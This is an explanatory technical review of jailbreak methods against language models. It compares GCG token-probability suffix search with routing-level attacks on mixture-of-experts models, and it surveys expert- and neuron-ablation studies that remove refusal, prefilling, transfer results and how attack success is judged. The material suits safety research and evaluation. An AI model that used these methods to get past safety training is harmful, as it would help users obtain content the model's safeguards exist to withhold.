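# Adversarial suffixes that target expert routing in mixture-of-experts language models, compared with token-probability attacks such as GCG

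## Mixture-of-experts models, refusal and adversarial suffixes

A mixture-of-experts language model uses only part of its network to process each piece of text. A small component called the router chooses which part. Many recent large models have this design. An adversarial suffix is a string, found by automated search, that an attacker adds to a request so that a safety-trained model answers where it would normally refuse. Since 2023 the standard search method has been Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for strings that raise the probability of chosen output words. *RouteHijack* (Xu and Belguith, May 2026) and *MISROUTER* (Fei, He and colleagues, May 2026), both preprints, target the router's choices instead.

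### The mixture-of-experts layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called its hidden state. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets a token's hidden state draw on the tokens before it, and a feed-forward block then transforms each hidden state separately. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's hidden state to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The boundary token is the last input token before the answer begins. Its hidden state depends on everything before it, so a few added tokens can change how the answer starts.

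In an ordinary ("dense") model all tokens go through the same feed-forward block. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that block with $N$ parallel ones, the experts, and runs only $K$ of them for any token. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, give the usual formulas. For a token with hidden state $x$, the router first computes a score for each expert $i$ from a learned vector $w_i$:

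$$z_i = w_i \cdot x$$

Softmax then turns the scores into the routing distribution, a set of positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j}}$$

Top-K selection keeps the set $T$ of the $K$ experts with the highest values and drops the rest. The layer adds a weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs to the hidden state:

$$y = x + \sum_{i \in T} g_i \, E_i(x)$$

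Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. The weight $g_i$ equals $p_i$ in some models, while others rescale the selected weights to sum to 1.

If four experts have scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and $K$ is 2, the routing distribution is about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Only the first two experts run, with those weights or, if the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, with 0.73 and 0.27. If a change in the text raises the third score from 0 to 0.9, the same two experts are selected, but at 1.1 the third expert replaces the second. The selection can therefore change abruptly even though the scores vary smoothly with the hidden state.

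Experts develop any specialization during training; nobody assigns them subjects. Without a constraint, a router may also send nearly all tokens to a few experts, so Dai and colleagues add a training penalty for uneven use.

The model chooses experts for every token at every mixture-of-experts layer. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) lists Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, as having 48 layers with 8 of 128 experts active in each. This means that 384 of the model's 6,144 experts process each token.

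Designs differ in which experts the router controls. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, is a plain sparse model: each layer has eight experts, and all of them compete for selection. DeepSeekMoE adds shared experts, which process every token whatever the router's scores are:

$$y = x + \sum_{j \in \text{shared}} E_j(x) + \sum_{i \in T} g_i \, E_i(x)$$

Dai and colleagues meant the shared experts to hold common knowledge so that the routed experts wouldn't each have to learn it. They also split the experts into smaller ones, which increases the number of possible combinations. Choosing 2 of 16 experts allows 120 combinations, while choosing 8 of 64 allows more than 4.4 billion.

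Grouped designs further limit which experts the router can choose. In *Pangu Pro MoE*, Huawei's Pangu Team (2025) divided 64 routed experts into eight groups, typically one per computing device, and had the router take the best-scoring expert from each group. This keeps the devices equally busy. The model also has four shared experts, so it is both a grouped and a shared-expert design. An attacker cannot switch off a shared expert by changing the routing, and in a grouped model can replace a routed expert only with another from the same group.

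*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model that illustrates the current scale. It has 1.6 trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a network), of which 49 billion, about 3%, are active for any one token. Unlike in the formulas above, its router scores experts with a function other than softmax, and in the first few layers a fixed rule assigns experts based only on the token's identity. In those layers, added text therefore cannot change which experts process the original request's tokens.

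### Refusal and the attacks on it

After pretraining on a very large body of text, a language model will continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests. They may give it sample refusals to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), reward it for answers that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or train it directly on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation). Many services also add filters outside the model that block unsafe requests or responses.

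Such training makes refusal likely but does not reliably remove the ability to answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older dense model from Meta, without any attack. On the first pass, their strictest evaluator for this model flagged no harmful answers. When they sampled 100 answers to each request at an ordinary randomness setting, the same evaluator flagged at least one harmful answer for 25 of the 50 requests. Some of these may be evaluator errors, since 100 answers per request give the evaluator more chances to mislabel one as harmful. Still, the result is consistent with refusal being a strong tendency, which an attacker can try to weaken.

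A jailbreak is any input that gets a safety-trained model to do what it would otherwise refuse. People write many jailbreaks themselves by wrapping a request in a role-play or a hypothetical story. Adversarial suffixes are instead found by a program that starts with arbitrary tokens, swaps some of them, measures whether the result has moved towards a stated objective, and repeats. The string is still called a suffix when it comes before the request, as it does in Fei and colleagues' work. They search for a new string for each request, while Xu and Belguith mostly use a universal suffix, which is optimised on a small batch of requests and then reused on others. A universal suffix needs only one search for many requests, but it has to work on requests that were not used in that search.

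The comparison between GCG and the two newer attacks comes down to the objective. Write $q$ for the request, $s$ for the added string and $L$ for the quantity that the search tries to make small. Each method looks for

$$s^* = \arg\min_s L(q, s)$$

over strings of tokens, and the attacker's freedom is the same: to change text. In a token-probability attack such as GCG, $L$ is low when the model gives high probability to a chosen opening, usually one that sounds like consent. In a routing-level attack, $L$ is low when the routing distribution favours experts that are more active when the model complies and avoids those that are more active when it refuses. RouteHijack and Misrouter both add a term about output words to their routing objective, so the contrast is one of emphasis. The case for aiming at the router assumes that refusal depends on particular experts and that added text can steer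 selection away from them.

### What the attacker knows

White-box, grey-box and black-box describe how much an attacker knows about the target model. A white-box attacker has the weights and can read every internal quantity, including router scores, while a black-box attacker can only send text and read the reply. Grey-box access falls between the two, and authors define it differently. Fei and colleagues use the term for a target fine-tuned from an open-weight model, where the attacker can inspect the original model but not the fine-tuned version.

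These labels describe the attacker's access to the target model. GCG, RouteHijack and Misrouter all need access to some model's internals during the search. When the target is closed, the attacker prepares the string on an open-weight surrogate, ideally from the same model family, and hopes that it transfers to the target. Fei and colleagues call a test against a commercial service black-box even though the preparation was entirely white-box.

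An attacker's knowledge of a model is also separate from the ability to alter it. Earlier attacks on mixture-of-experts models disabled experts or rewrote router scores while the model was running, which requires control of the machine. Both 2026 preprints describe input-only attacks, in which the attacker changes only the text.

### Measuring success

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which a judge rates the response as harmful. For $n$ requests $q_i$, with up to $K_i$ responses $y_{it}$ to request $i$ and a judge $J$ that returns 1 for a success, Nguyen and colleagues write it as

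$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K_i : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

$K_i$ is the number of attempts, not the $K$ in top-K selection. An attack counts as successful if any of the allowed attempts succeeds. If each independent attempt works 1% of the time, the expected ASR is 1% with one attempt and about 60% with 90, so an ASR is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

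The judge matters even more. The cheapest kind looks for stock phrases of refusal and counts a success when it finds none. Other judges are classifiers trained on labelled responses, or general language models with written instructions. StrongREJECT supplies one such set of instructions: a refusal scores zero, and any other answer earns a score between 0 and 1 for how specific and how convincing it is. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three dense models and scored them in three ways. Four of the attacks, averaged over the models, show how far the methods disagree:

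| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Language model with StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The translation attack drops from first of the eight attacks to last depending on the judge. When the researchers read its 50 selected responses from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing nor helping. GCG and DeepInception tie in the first column, and each beats the other in one other column. No judge is the strictest for every attack, and the table can't show which judge is right without human labels for the individual responses.

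*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on 400 responses. The best judge, JADES, matched the human labels 92.3% of the time, and a StrongREJECT-style judge matched them 89.5% of the time. JADES counted 5.8% of failed attempts as successes, so on similar responses an attack that never worked would still score about 6%. On a second, harder set, which left out plain refusals, human annotators labeled as failures about a third of the responses that the JailbreakBench judge had labeled as successes.

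Both routing preprints rely mainly on Llama-Guard-3-8B, a Meta model that labels text as safe or unsafe. A response can contain harmful language without answering the request, which Mu describes as a general problem for moderation classifiers, although Mu did not test Llama Guard. Xu and Belguith add a second classifier and human checks for unclear cases. Fei and colleagues intend a success to be informative as well as unsafe, but they count successes by Llama Guard's "unsafe" label.

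The test requests come from two public collections, AdvBench and StrongREJECT. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests from the same 2023 work as GCG. Because it contains many near-duplicates, Nguyen and colleagues used a reduced list of 50. StrongREJECT is the name of both a collection of 313 requests and a set of scoring instructions. Both routing preprints use only the requests, with Llama Guard for scoring. The choice of collection alone can change the result. In Fei and colleagues' tests on an open-weight DeepSeek model, one hand-designed prompting method succeeded on 98% of AdvBench requests and 81.7% of StrongREJECT requests, with the same judge.

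Small test sets add noise. Fei and colleagues' rates move in steps of 2 percentage points on AdvBench and about 1.7 on StrongREJECT, which is consistent with samples of 50 and 60 requests. If the true rate is near 50%, a result on 50 requests has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way. With all 313 StrongREJECT requests, which Xu and Belguith used, the margin falls to about 6 points. Success rates without an attack also differ between models. Nguyen and colleagues' StrongREJECT-style judge counted 24% of Vicuna-7B's unattacked answers as successes, and none of Llama 2's.

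## How GCG optimises token probabilities

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG to automate a technique from hand-written jailbreaks. Some of these told the model to begin its reply with "Sure", because a model that has started to agree tends to continue with an answer. GCG searches for a suffix that makes an agreeing first sentence likely, and the model then generates the rest of the answer.

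### The target opening and the loss

For each request, the attacker writes a target opening, usually "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. Zou and colleagues did not use a complete harmful answer as the target because a request has many possible answers, and the model may assign the chosen one a low probability. A complete answer would also tie the suffix to a single request. The word "Sure" alone is too short, since a suffix could make it likely just by changing the subject and asking for a joke. Restating the request keeps the model on topic.

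Write $t_1, \dots, t_H$ for the tokens of the opening. The probability of the whole opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it. GCG's loss, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of that product:

$$L(q, s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log P(t_i \mid q, s, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The loss is 0 when the opening is certain and grows as the opening becomes less likely. For example, if an opening has three tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, its overall probability is 0.072 and its loss is 2.63, of which the first token contributes 2.30. In a case like this, the search mostly has to make the first token likely, because the other two are already likely to follow it.

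### One step of the search

Tokens are discrete, so the search can only replace whole tokens and test the result. A ten-token suffix over a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 320,000 possible single-token replacements, and testing them all would mean running the model on each one.

GCG uses a gradient to narrow the field. A one-hot vector represents each token choice as a list with one entry per vocabulary item: 1 for the chosen token and 0 for all the others. The model's formulas still give a loss if the entries are fractions, so it is possible to compute the slope of the loss with respect to each entry. If $g_a$ is the slope for the current token at some position and $g_b$ is the slope for another token, then swapping the first for the second changes the loss by roughly

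$$\Delta L \approx g_b - g_a$$

A single backward pass, which works through the model's calculation in reverse, gives all these slopes. At each position, $g_a$ is the same for every candidate, so the tokens with the most negative slopes look best. The estimate is crude because it uses a slope, which describes a tiny change, to predict the effect of replacing a whole token.

GCG uses the gradient to shortlist promising tokens for each position, then draws a random batch of single-token replacements from the shortlists. It runs the model on each candidate suffix to get the exact loss, keeps the suffix with the lowest loss, and repeats the process with a new gradient.

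In an invented example, a model has a vocabulary of three words, "yes", "tea" and "moon". The target opening is "yes", and the current two-word suffix, "tea tea", has a loss of 2.0. The shortlist keeps two words for each position.

| Candidate suffix | Loss estimated from the gradient | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|
| moon tea | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| tea yes | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| yes tea | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| tea moon | 2.3 | not computed |

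At the second position, "moon" looks worse than the current word and is left off the shortlist. The gradient favours "moon tea", but the exact calculation shows it would increase the loss. GCG picks "tea yes", which raises the probability of the target opening from about 14% to 20%.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a faster variant of GCG that replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one but keeps the same loss and candidate evaluation. This shows that the gradient plays a limited role.

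Most of GCG's components already existed. AutoPrompt, a 2020 method, also used gradients to propose token replacements and then tested them, but at each step it tested replacements at only one position, chosen in advance. In GCG, a single batch can include replacements at any position. Zou and colleagues compared the two methods, with the same number of candidates per step, by trying to make Vicuna-7B, an open-weight chat model, produce exact harmful strings. AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% of the strings and GCG on 88%.

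### One suffix for many requests and models

The idea of one string that works on any input is older than safety-trained chatbots. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) pointed out that such a string appeals to attackers because, once somebody has found it, anyone can use it without access to the target model.

To find a universal suffix, GCG adds up the losses over several requests $q_j$, each with its own target opening $t^{(j)}$, and if desired over several models $m$:

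$$L(s) = \sum_{m} \sum_{j} -\log P_m\left(t^{(j)} \mid q_j, s\right)$$

GCG sums the gradients from different requests, after limiting the size of each so that no single request dominates. Zou and colleagues found that the search worked better when it started with one request and added the next only once the suffix succeeded on the earlier ones. Summing gradients across models is straightforward only if the models split text into the same tokens, since otherwise the entries of their one-hot vectors refer to different tokens.

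### The results of 2023

Zou and colleagues first tested GCG on models whose weights they had. They optimised one suffix per model on 25 AdvBench requests and tried it on 100 new ones. The suffix succeeded on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt also reached 98% on Vicuna but only 35% on Llama 2, so Vicuna was too easy a target to separate the two methods. On Llama 2, GCG's shared suffix worked on 88% of the 25 requests used to optimise it, compared with 56% when GCG optimised a separate suffix for each of 100 requests.

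The transfer results attracted more attention. The researchers optimised two suffixes on the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna, and a third on those two models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open-weight model. They then tested the suffixes on commercial models using 388 requests.

| Target model | Request alone | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | Three suffixes joined together | At least one string works |
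|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 24.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 38.4% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 14.4% | 66.0% |

In the last column, the attacker can try up to four strings per request, so the results aren't comparable with an ASR for a single suffix. For PaLM-2, Google's model at the time, Zou and colleagues also sampled eight answers and counted a success if any was harmful. All the targets are early versions from 2023, and the researchers expected their published examples to stop working after they disclosed the results to the companies.

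*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* suggests that the success rates on GPT models may be high partly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's responses. This training makes Vicuna partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and attacks are known to transfer better between a model and its copy than between unrelated models. The low success rates on Claude 2 fit this explanation, although Claude's chat interface also seemed to filter some inputs before they reached the model.

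Longer optimisation did not always improve transfer. When the suffix was optimised on four models, its success against the commercial models rose at first as the loss fell, then declined while the loss kept falling slowly. The suffix was apparently becoming too specialised to those four models.

### The later record

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested suffix transfer on 13 open-weight models. They ran the search three times for each of three sets of source models from the 2023 work, and reported how much a suffix raised the ASR compared with the request alone. They judged responses with Llama Guard instead of checking for refusal phrases. Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, but the average gain was zero on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Gemma-7B and one version of Starling-7B.

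How well a model resisted the suffixes seemed to depend heavily on how its developers had trained it for safety. The six models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback or direct preference optimisation resisted far better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning alone. For the models with supervised fine-tuning alone, the search found working suffixes within a few steps, and these also worked on new requests from quite different subject areas. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. When Meade and colleagues optimised suffixes directly on the 13B version, the average gain on that model was only 4 percentage points.

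Meade and colleagues question how reliably suffixes transfer, but their results do not show that the 2023 figures were wrong. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They also stopped each search after 24 hours, when many had not converged, and they say that transferable suffixes may exist for the more resistant models. The 84% on Llama 2 comes from one suffix found in one search, so it can't show how much the outcome varies from run to run. When Meade and colleagues optimised three suffixes on both sizes of Llama 2 together, two of the three got no harmful answers to AdvBench requests from either model. The 2025 journal version, retitled *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, calls the transfer "poor and inconsistent".

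In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked newer models directly and did not test transfer. With GPT-4o as the judge, GCG succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% with a Llama model of 1 billion and 4.0% with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They attribute the decline to model size, but that is hard to establish from three models by three developers, especially as the largest is also a mixture-of-experts model that reasons in text before it answers. They also deliberately kept the search budget small, so a longer search might have succeeded more often on the largest model.

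### From a likely opening to a harmful answer

The probability that a model gives the target opening $t$ and then a harmful continuation $h$ is a product of two factors:

$$P(t, h \mid q, s) = P(t \mid q, s) \times P(h \mid q, s, t)$$

GCG's loss measures only the first factor. The attack depends on the second already being high, and there is good evidence that it is fairly high in many models.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained models with their base models in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They fed both versions the same harmful answers to 330 requests and measured how much their predictions differed at each token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, which means safety training had mainly changed how the models begin their answers.

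In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B without safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but the rate fell to 2.1% when they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". A base model already continues a refusal as a refusal, so safety training can achieve a lot by making those first words likely. But an attacker who changes the first words avoids most of what the training added. Qi and colleagues therefore call the affirmative opening a "surrogate objective", which stands in for the attacker's real goal because it is easier to optimise.

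An attacker who controls how the model generates text can write the start of the answer directly, a technique known as prefilling, so the first factor no longer matters. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first tokens of a harmful answer and let it continue. With 5 tokens in place, 42.1% of the results were harmful according to their GPT-4 judge. With 40 tokens, the figure was 57.0%, so more than two in five results were still not harmful. GCG scored 36.5% on the same set of requests. GCG could exceed the prefilling figures, though, because a suffix stays in the input and can influence the continuation as well as the opening.

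An attack can fail even after the model writes "Sure, here is", because the model may refuse a sentence later. Xu, Belguith and colleagues say that this often happens to GCG on modern models, and that other answers become incoherent. They are arguing for their own method, and they cite earlier work rather than counting such answers. But there is independent evidence that models have the information they would need to switch to a refusal partway through an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers and examined the model's hidden states there. The longer the harmful answer had continued, the more clearly those states marked it as harmful. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary tokens of the answer, which may be why a model can continue a harmful answer without refusing.

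On the small Qwen model, Tan and colleagues found that 93.3% of answers contained no refusal phrase, while GPT-4o judged 62.6% harmful. For the Llama model, the figures were 68.7% and 39.9%. If a model had gone back to refusing in the usual words, both measures would have counted the answer as a failed attack. The differences of about 30 points must therefore have other causes, such as irrelevant text, unusually worded refusals or mistakes by the judge.

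The second factor also depends on training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. The success rate of prefilling with 40 tokens dropped from 57.0% to 4.5%, and GCG's success rate on AdvBench dropped from 65.6% to 19.0%. The training may also have made the target opening harder to reach, because about half of the safety examples were plain refusals from the first token, so GCG's drop doesn't prove that the original model had been failing to turn back. More recently, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged form of preference training with the standard form on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers, the staged version suppressed the unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly. Making the target opening likely should therefore help an attacker less against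 a model trained this way.

### What the loss leaves out

GCG's loss depends only on the model's output probabilities and has no term for attention, hidden states or the router. Two suffixes that make the target opening equally likely therefore have the same loss, even if the model's internal computations differ.

GCG's search also changes attention inside the model, even though its loss does not measure attention. *Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) ran GCG on four dense models and measured attention from the last input token to the harmful request, relative to the same request with no suffix. On Google's Gemma2-9B-It, the median fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. The suffix length stayed the same throughout, so extra text alone cannot explain the fall. It is harder to tell whether lower attention caused the attacks to succeed, because both developed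 together over the search.

Routing can change in the same incidental way when the target is a mixture-of-experts model. Xu, Belguith and colleagues argue that GCG has only a weak influence on expert selection, and that top-K selection disrupts the gradient on which GCG relies. The second point is right for the shortlist, because the gradient treats the current selection of experts as fixed and so misses the effect of a replacement token that would bring in a different expert. But GCG then runs the model on every candidate in the batch, and the router selects experts afresh in each run, so the exact loss includes the effect of any change of experts. Steering tokens away from refusal-associated experts helps a candidate only if it also makes the target opening more likely.

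## Whether refusal depends on a small set of experts

The argument for attacking the router starts from a claim by Xu, Belguith and colleagues that safety behaviour is located in a small subset of experts, which the router selects more often when the model refuses.

If refusal depends on a small set of experts, the router has to select those experts more often when the model refuses than when it complies, and removing them has to reduce refusals by much more than removing the same number of others. The model also has to stay coherent after the removal, because a model that produces gibberish has stopped refusing without becoming useful to an attacker. Several groups have tested this by altering open-weight models while they run.

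### Switching off experts and neurons

In *SAFEx* (2025), Lai, Liao and colleagues recorded which experts four models used most on harmful requests and on jailbreak versions of the same requests. They reasoned that an expert heavily used in both cases probably helps recognise harmful content, while one that drops out of the top ranks under a jailbreak probably helps produce the refusal. They then switched off only the second group. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching off 12 of 6,144 experts lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 93.6% to 71.6%. In Mixtral, switching off two of 256 experts lowered it from 70.8% to 51.2%. In two smaller models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, switching off five experts each lowered it by 21 to 22 percentage points.

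Switching off fewer than 1% of the experts lowered refusals by about 20 points, which is the best evidence that a few experts matter out of proportion to their number. Lai and colleagues don't report switching off the same number of random experts, but another of their tests partly makes up for this. They normally kept only experts that ranked high in repeated samples of requests. Without this check, they selected 15 experts in Qwen3, and switching those off lowered refusals by only 7 points, so it matters which experts are switched off. Even without the 12 experts that passed the check, Qwen3 still refused more than seven in ten requests. The study also counts refusals rather than harmful answers, so some of the drop could come from gibberish replies.

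SteerMoE, from *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026), also overrides the router. According to *MASCing* (2026), it picks experts by how much their activation rates differ between two sets of prompts, then forces them on or off. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) reports attack success rates of 20–40% in most tests of routing-based methods, including SteerMoE and SAFEx.

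Te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) report much higher figures in *Large Language Lobotomy*. They paired 390 harmful requests with harmless ones that differed in as few words as possible, and trained a small classifier to tell the two kinds apart using only which experts the router selected. They ranked the experts by their influence on the classifier, then switched them off in that order until the model gave a harmful answer or became incoherent. The average ASR over eight models rose from 7.3% to 70.4%. Switching off the same number of random experts gave an ASR of 16.9%, so the ranking identifies experts that matter for refusal.

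But the 70.4% depends on stopping the removal of experts at the right point for each request, which gives the attacker many attempts. When te Lintelo and colleagues switched off the same share of experts for every request, the ASR was 27.5% with the top 20% of the experts they had linked to refusal switched off, and 24.8% with the top 40%. A model might answer a request harmfully with 10% of experts missing, refuse it at 15% and write gibberish at 20%. If refusal had its own separate set of experts, removing more of them should make refusals steadily rarer.

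Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *GateBreaker*, disabled individual neurons rather than whole experts. An expert contains many neurons, each of which computes one number from the token's hidden state. The researchers selected the experts that each layer used most on harmful prompts, then disabled only the neurons in them that responded much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. They did the same for shared experts. Across eight models, disabling at most 2.9% of the neurons in the targeted expert layers raised the average ASR from 7.4% to 64.9%.

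GateBreaker has the strongest controls in this group of studies. Disabling the same number of random neurons gave an ASR of 7.8%, almost the same as no intervention, and 11.8% when the random neurons came from the same experts as the chosen ones. Partly suppressing the chosen neurons had a smaller effect than disabling them, with an ASR of 22.4% at 35% suppression and 45.0% at 65%. This is good evidence that the chosen neurons contribute causally to refusal. However, GateBreaker doesn't change the routing, so harmful requests still reach the same experts. The result supports the idea that refusal depends on computations inside experts, but it can't show that sending tokens to other experts would have the same effect.

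Jiang and colleagues (2026) change the routing in *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety*, and report average attack success rates of 0.90 and 0.98 on two benchmarks. Xu and colleagues describe the method, F-SOUR, as a randomised search over changes to the routing. These rates suggest that for almost any harmful request, some selection of experts will make the model comply. This is a weaker claim than saying that refusal depends on a small set of experts, because the search may find a different selection for each request.

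### How small the set is

GateBreaker selects few neurons, but they are spread over many experts. Under its selection rule, they came from 19% of the routed experts in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B and 75% in Mixtral. The average ASR was 37.0% with a third as many experts and 51.3% with two thirds as many. Restricting the intervention to the first half of the layers gave 40.8%. Wu and colleagues conclude that a dedicated "safety expert" may not exist, and that many frequently used experts jointly produce refusal. They point out that training pushes routers to spread tokens evenly across experts, and that a harmful request may differ from a harmless one by a single word.

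The two studies that switched off whole experts also differ greatly in how many they switched off. For a later version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, te Lintelo and colleagues switched off 11.4% of experts, or about 700, to reach an ASR of 67.2%. *SAFEx* needed to switch off 12 experts to reduce refusals by 22 points. These results are compatible if a few experts contribute a lot to refusal and many others contribute a little. An attacker might then need to switch off a dozen experts to get an occasional harmful answer, but hundreds to get harmful answers to most requests.

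Xu and colleagues varied the number of experts that RouteHijack targets, counting each layer's experts separately. The average ASR was 17.0% with 10% of the experts, 38.5% with 15% and 69.3% with 20%. In a model with 6,144 experts, 20% is more than 1,200. Xu and colleagues rank the experts before choosing them, so those added between 15% and 20% have weaker links to refusal or compliance than the earlier ones. Adding them still raised the ASR by about 31 points, compared with about 22 points for the step from 10% to 15%. If refusal were concentrated in the top-ranked experts, the second gain should have been smaller than the first.

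That pattern is indirect evidence against refusal depending on a very small set of experts. RouteHijack changes only the text, and a larger target set might make the search easier for reasons unrelated to which experts are involved in refusal. For example, text that can't shift one expert's scores may shift another's. The test is therefore better evidence of how many experts this attack needs than of how many the model uses to refuse.

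It is also unclear whether mixture-of-experts models concentrate refusal more than dense models do. *MASCing* cites work that found small groups of safety neurons in dense models, so mixture-of-experts models aren't the only ones in which a small fraction of neurons has a large effect. Lai and colleagues argue that the mixture-of-experts design makes models more fragile. Under their jailbreak prompts, refusals fell by 48.4 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 27.8 points in a dense Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters. But the first model uses only 3.3 billion parameters per token, and the two may also differ in training, so comparing this one pair can't isolate the effect of the experts.

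### What selection frequency measures

To choose which experts to remove, most of these studies begin by counting how often the router selects each one, which gives only a correlation. As te Lintelo and colleagues point out, the router may select an expert often on harmful requests because it selects that expert often on all text, while a rarely selected expert may cause the model to refuse.

Another problem is that harmful requests are often about weapons, drugs or fraud, and the router may respond to the subject whether or not the model refuses. According to *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026), *RASET* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that topic largely drives routing in safety-trained models. The paired requests in *Large Language Lobotomy* remove many differences in wording, but a question about a bomb and the same question about a cake still have different subjects.

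Xu and colleagues try to avoid this by keeping the request the same. They give the model a harmful request followed by either a refusal or a harmful answer, and compare the experts selected for the response tokens only, so the subject of the request can't explain the difference. The responses still differ in vocabulary, though. A refusal contains apologies and a harmful answer contains instructions, so an expert that mainly processes apologetic phrases would look associated with refusal even if earlier computation had already determined that the model would refuse. *RASET* describes a similar weakness in rankings based on how much an expert affects the text of a refusal. Such rankings may favour experts that support stock refusal phrases or general text quality.

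Marbut and colleagues tested whether selection frequency identifies the experts whose outputs are most useful for suppressing refusal. Their method is steering, which earlier work had developed on dense models. It averages the hidden states for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts, and takes the difference:

$$v = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Subtracting $v$ from the model's hidden states makes refusal less likely. On GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral and the small open model OLMoE, this succeeded 66% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's request).

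They then calculated $v$ from the output of one expert at a time. Experts with a large difference in selection frequency between harmful and harmless prompts gave better steering directions than randomly chosen experts only on GPT-OSS-20B, where the average ASR without a system prompt was 32% for the first group and 12% for the random group. On OLMoE there was no significant difference. On Mixtral with a short safety instruction, the random group did better, at 21% against 4%.

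These results don't rule out refusal-associated experts. Marbut and colleagues counted only the highest-scoring expert for each token, although in GPT-OSS-20B that expert gets just 1.1 times the weight of the fourth-ranked one. They also compared harmful with harmless prompts, so they may have found experts that detect harm and missed those that help to produce the refusal. *SAFEx* proposes a division that includes both kinds. Still, finding that the router selects an expert more often for harmful requests doesn't show that removing it will stop refusals.

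### Experts with several functions

An expert that helps with refusal may also be necessary for ordinary language. Xu and colleagues therefore penalize experts that are active on harmless text, subtracting the square of the expert's share of tokens in that text from its score. Suppose the router selects expert A for 60% of the tokens in refusals and 40% of those in harmful answers, and expert B for 15% and 5%. Before the penalty, A scores 0.20 and B scores 0.10. If A processes half of the tokens in harmless text and B a tenth, the penalties are 0.25 and 0.01. A's score falls to −0.05 and B's to 0.09, so B ranks higher. The penalty protects the model's general ability, but it may exclude experts that matter for refusal.

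Damage to general ability is visible in the results of te Lintelo and colleagues. They measured each model on five language and reasoning benchmarks after switching off the experts that gave the highest ASR:

| Model | Experts per layer | Experts switched off | ASR | Average change on benchmarks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 47.7% | 83.1% | −8.8 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 16 | 13.5% | 29.4% | −5.1 |
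| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 23.7% | 86.3% | −0.5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 17.4% | 68.4% | −2.7 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 64 | 20.0% | 76.9% | −2.1 |
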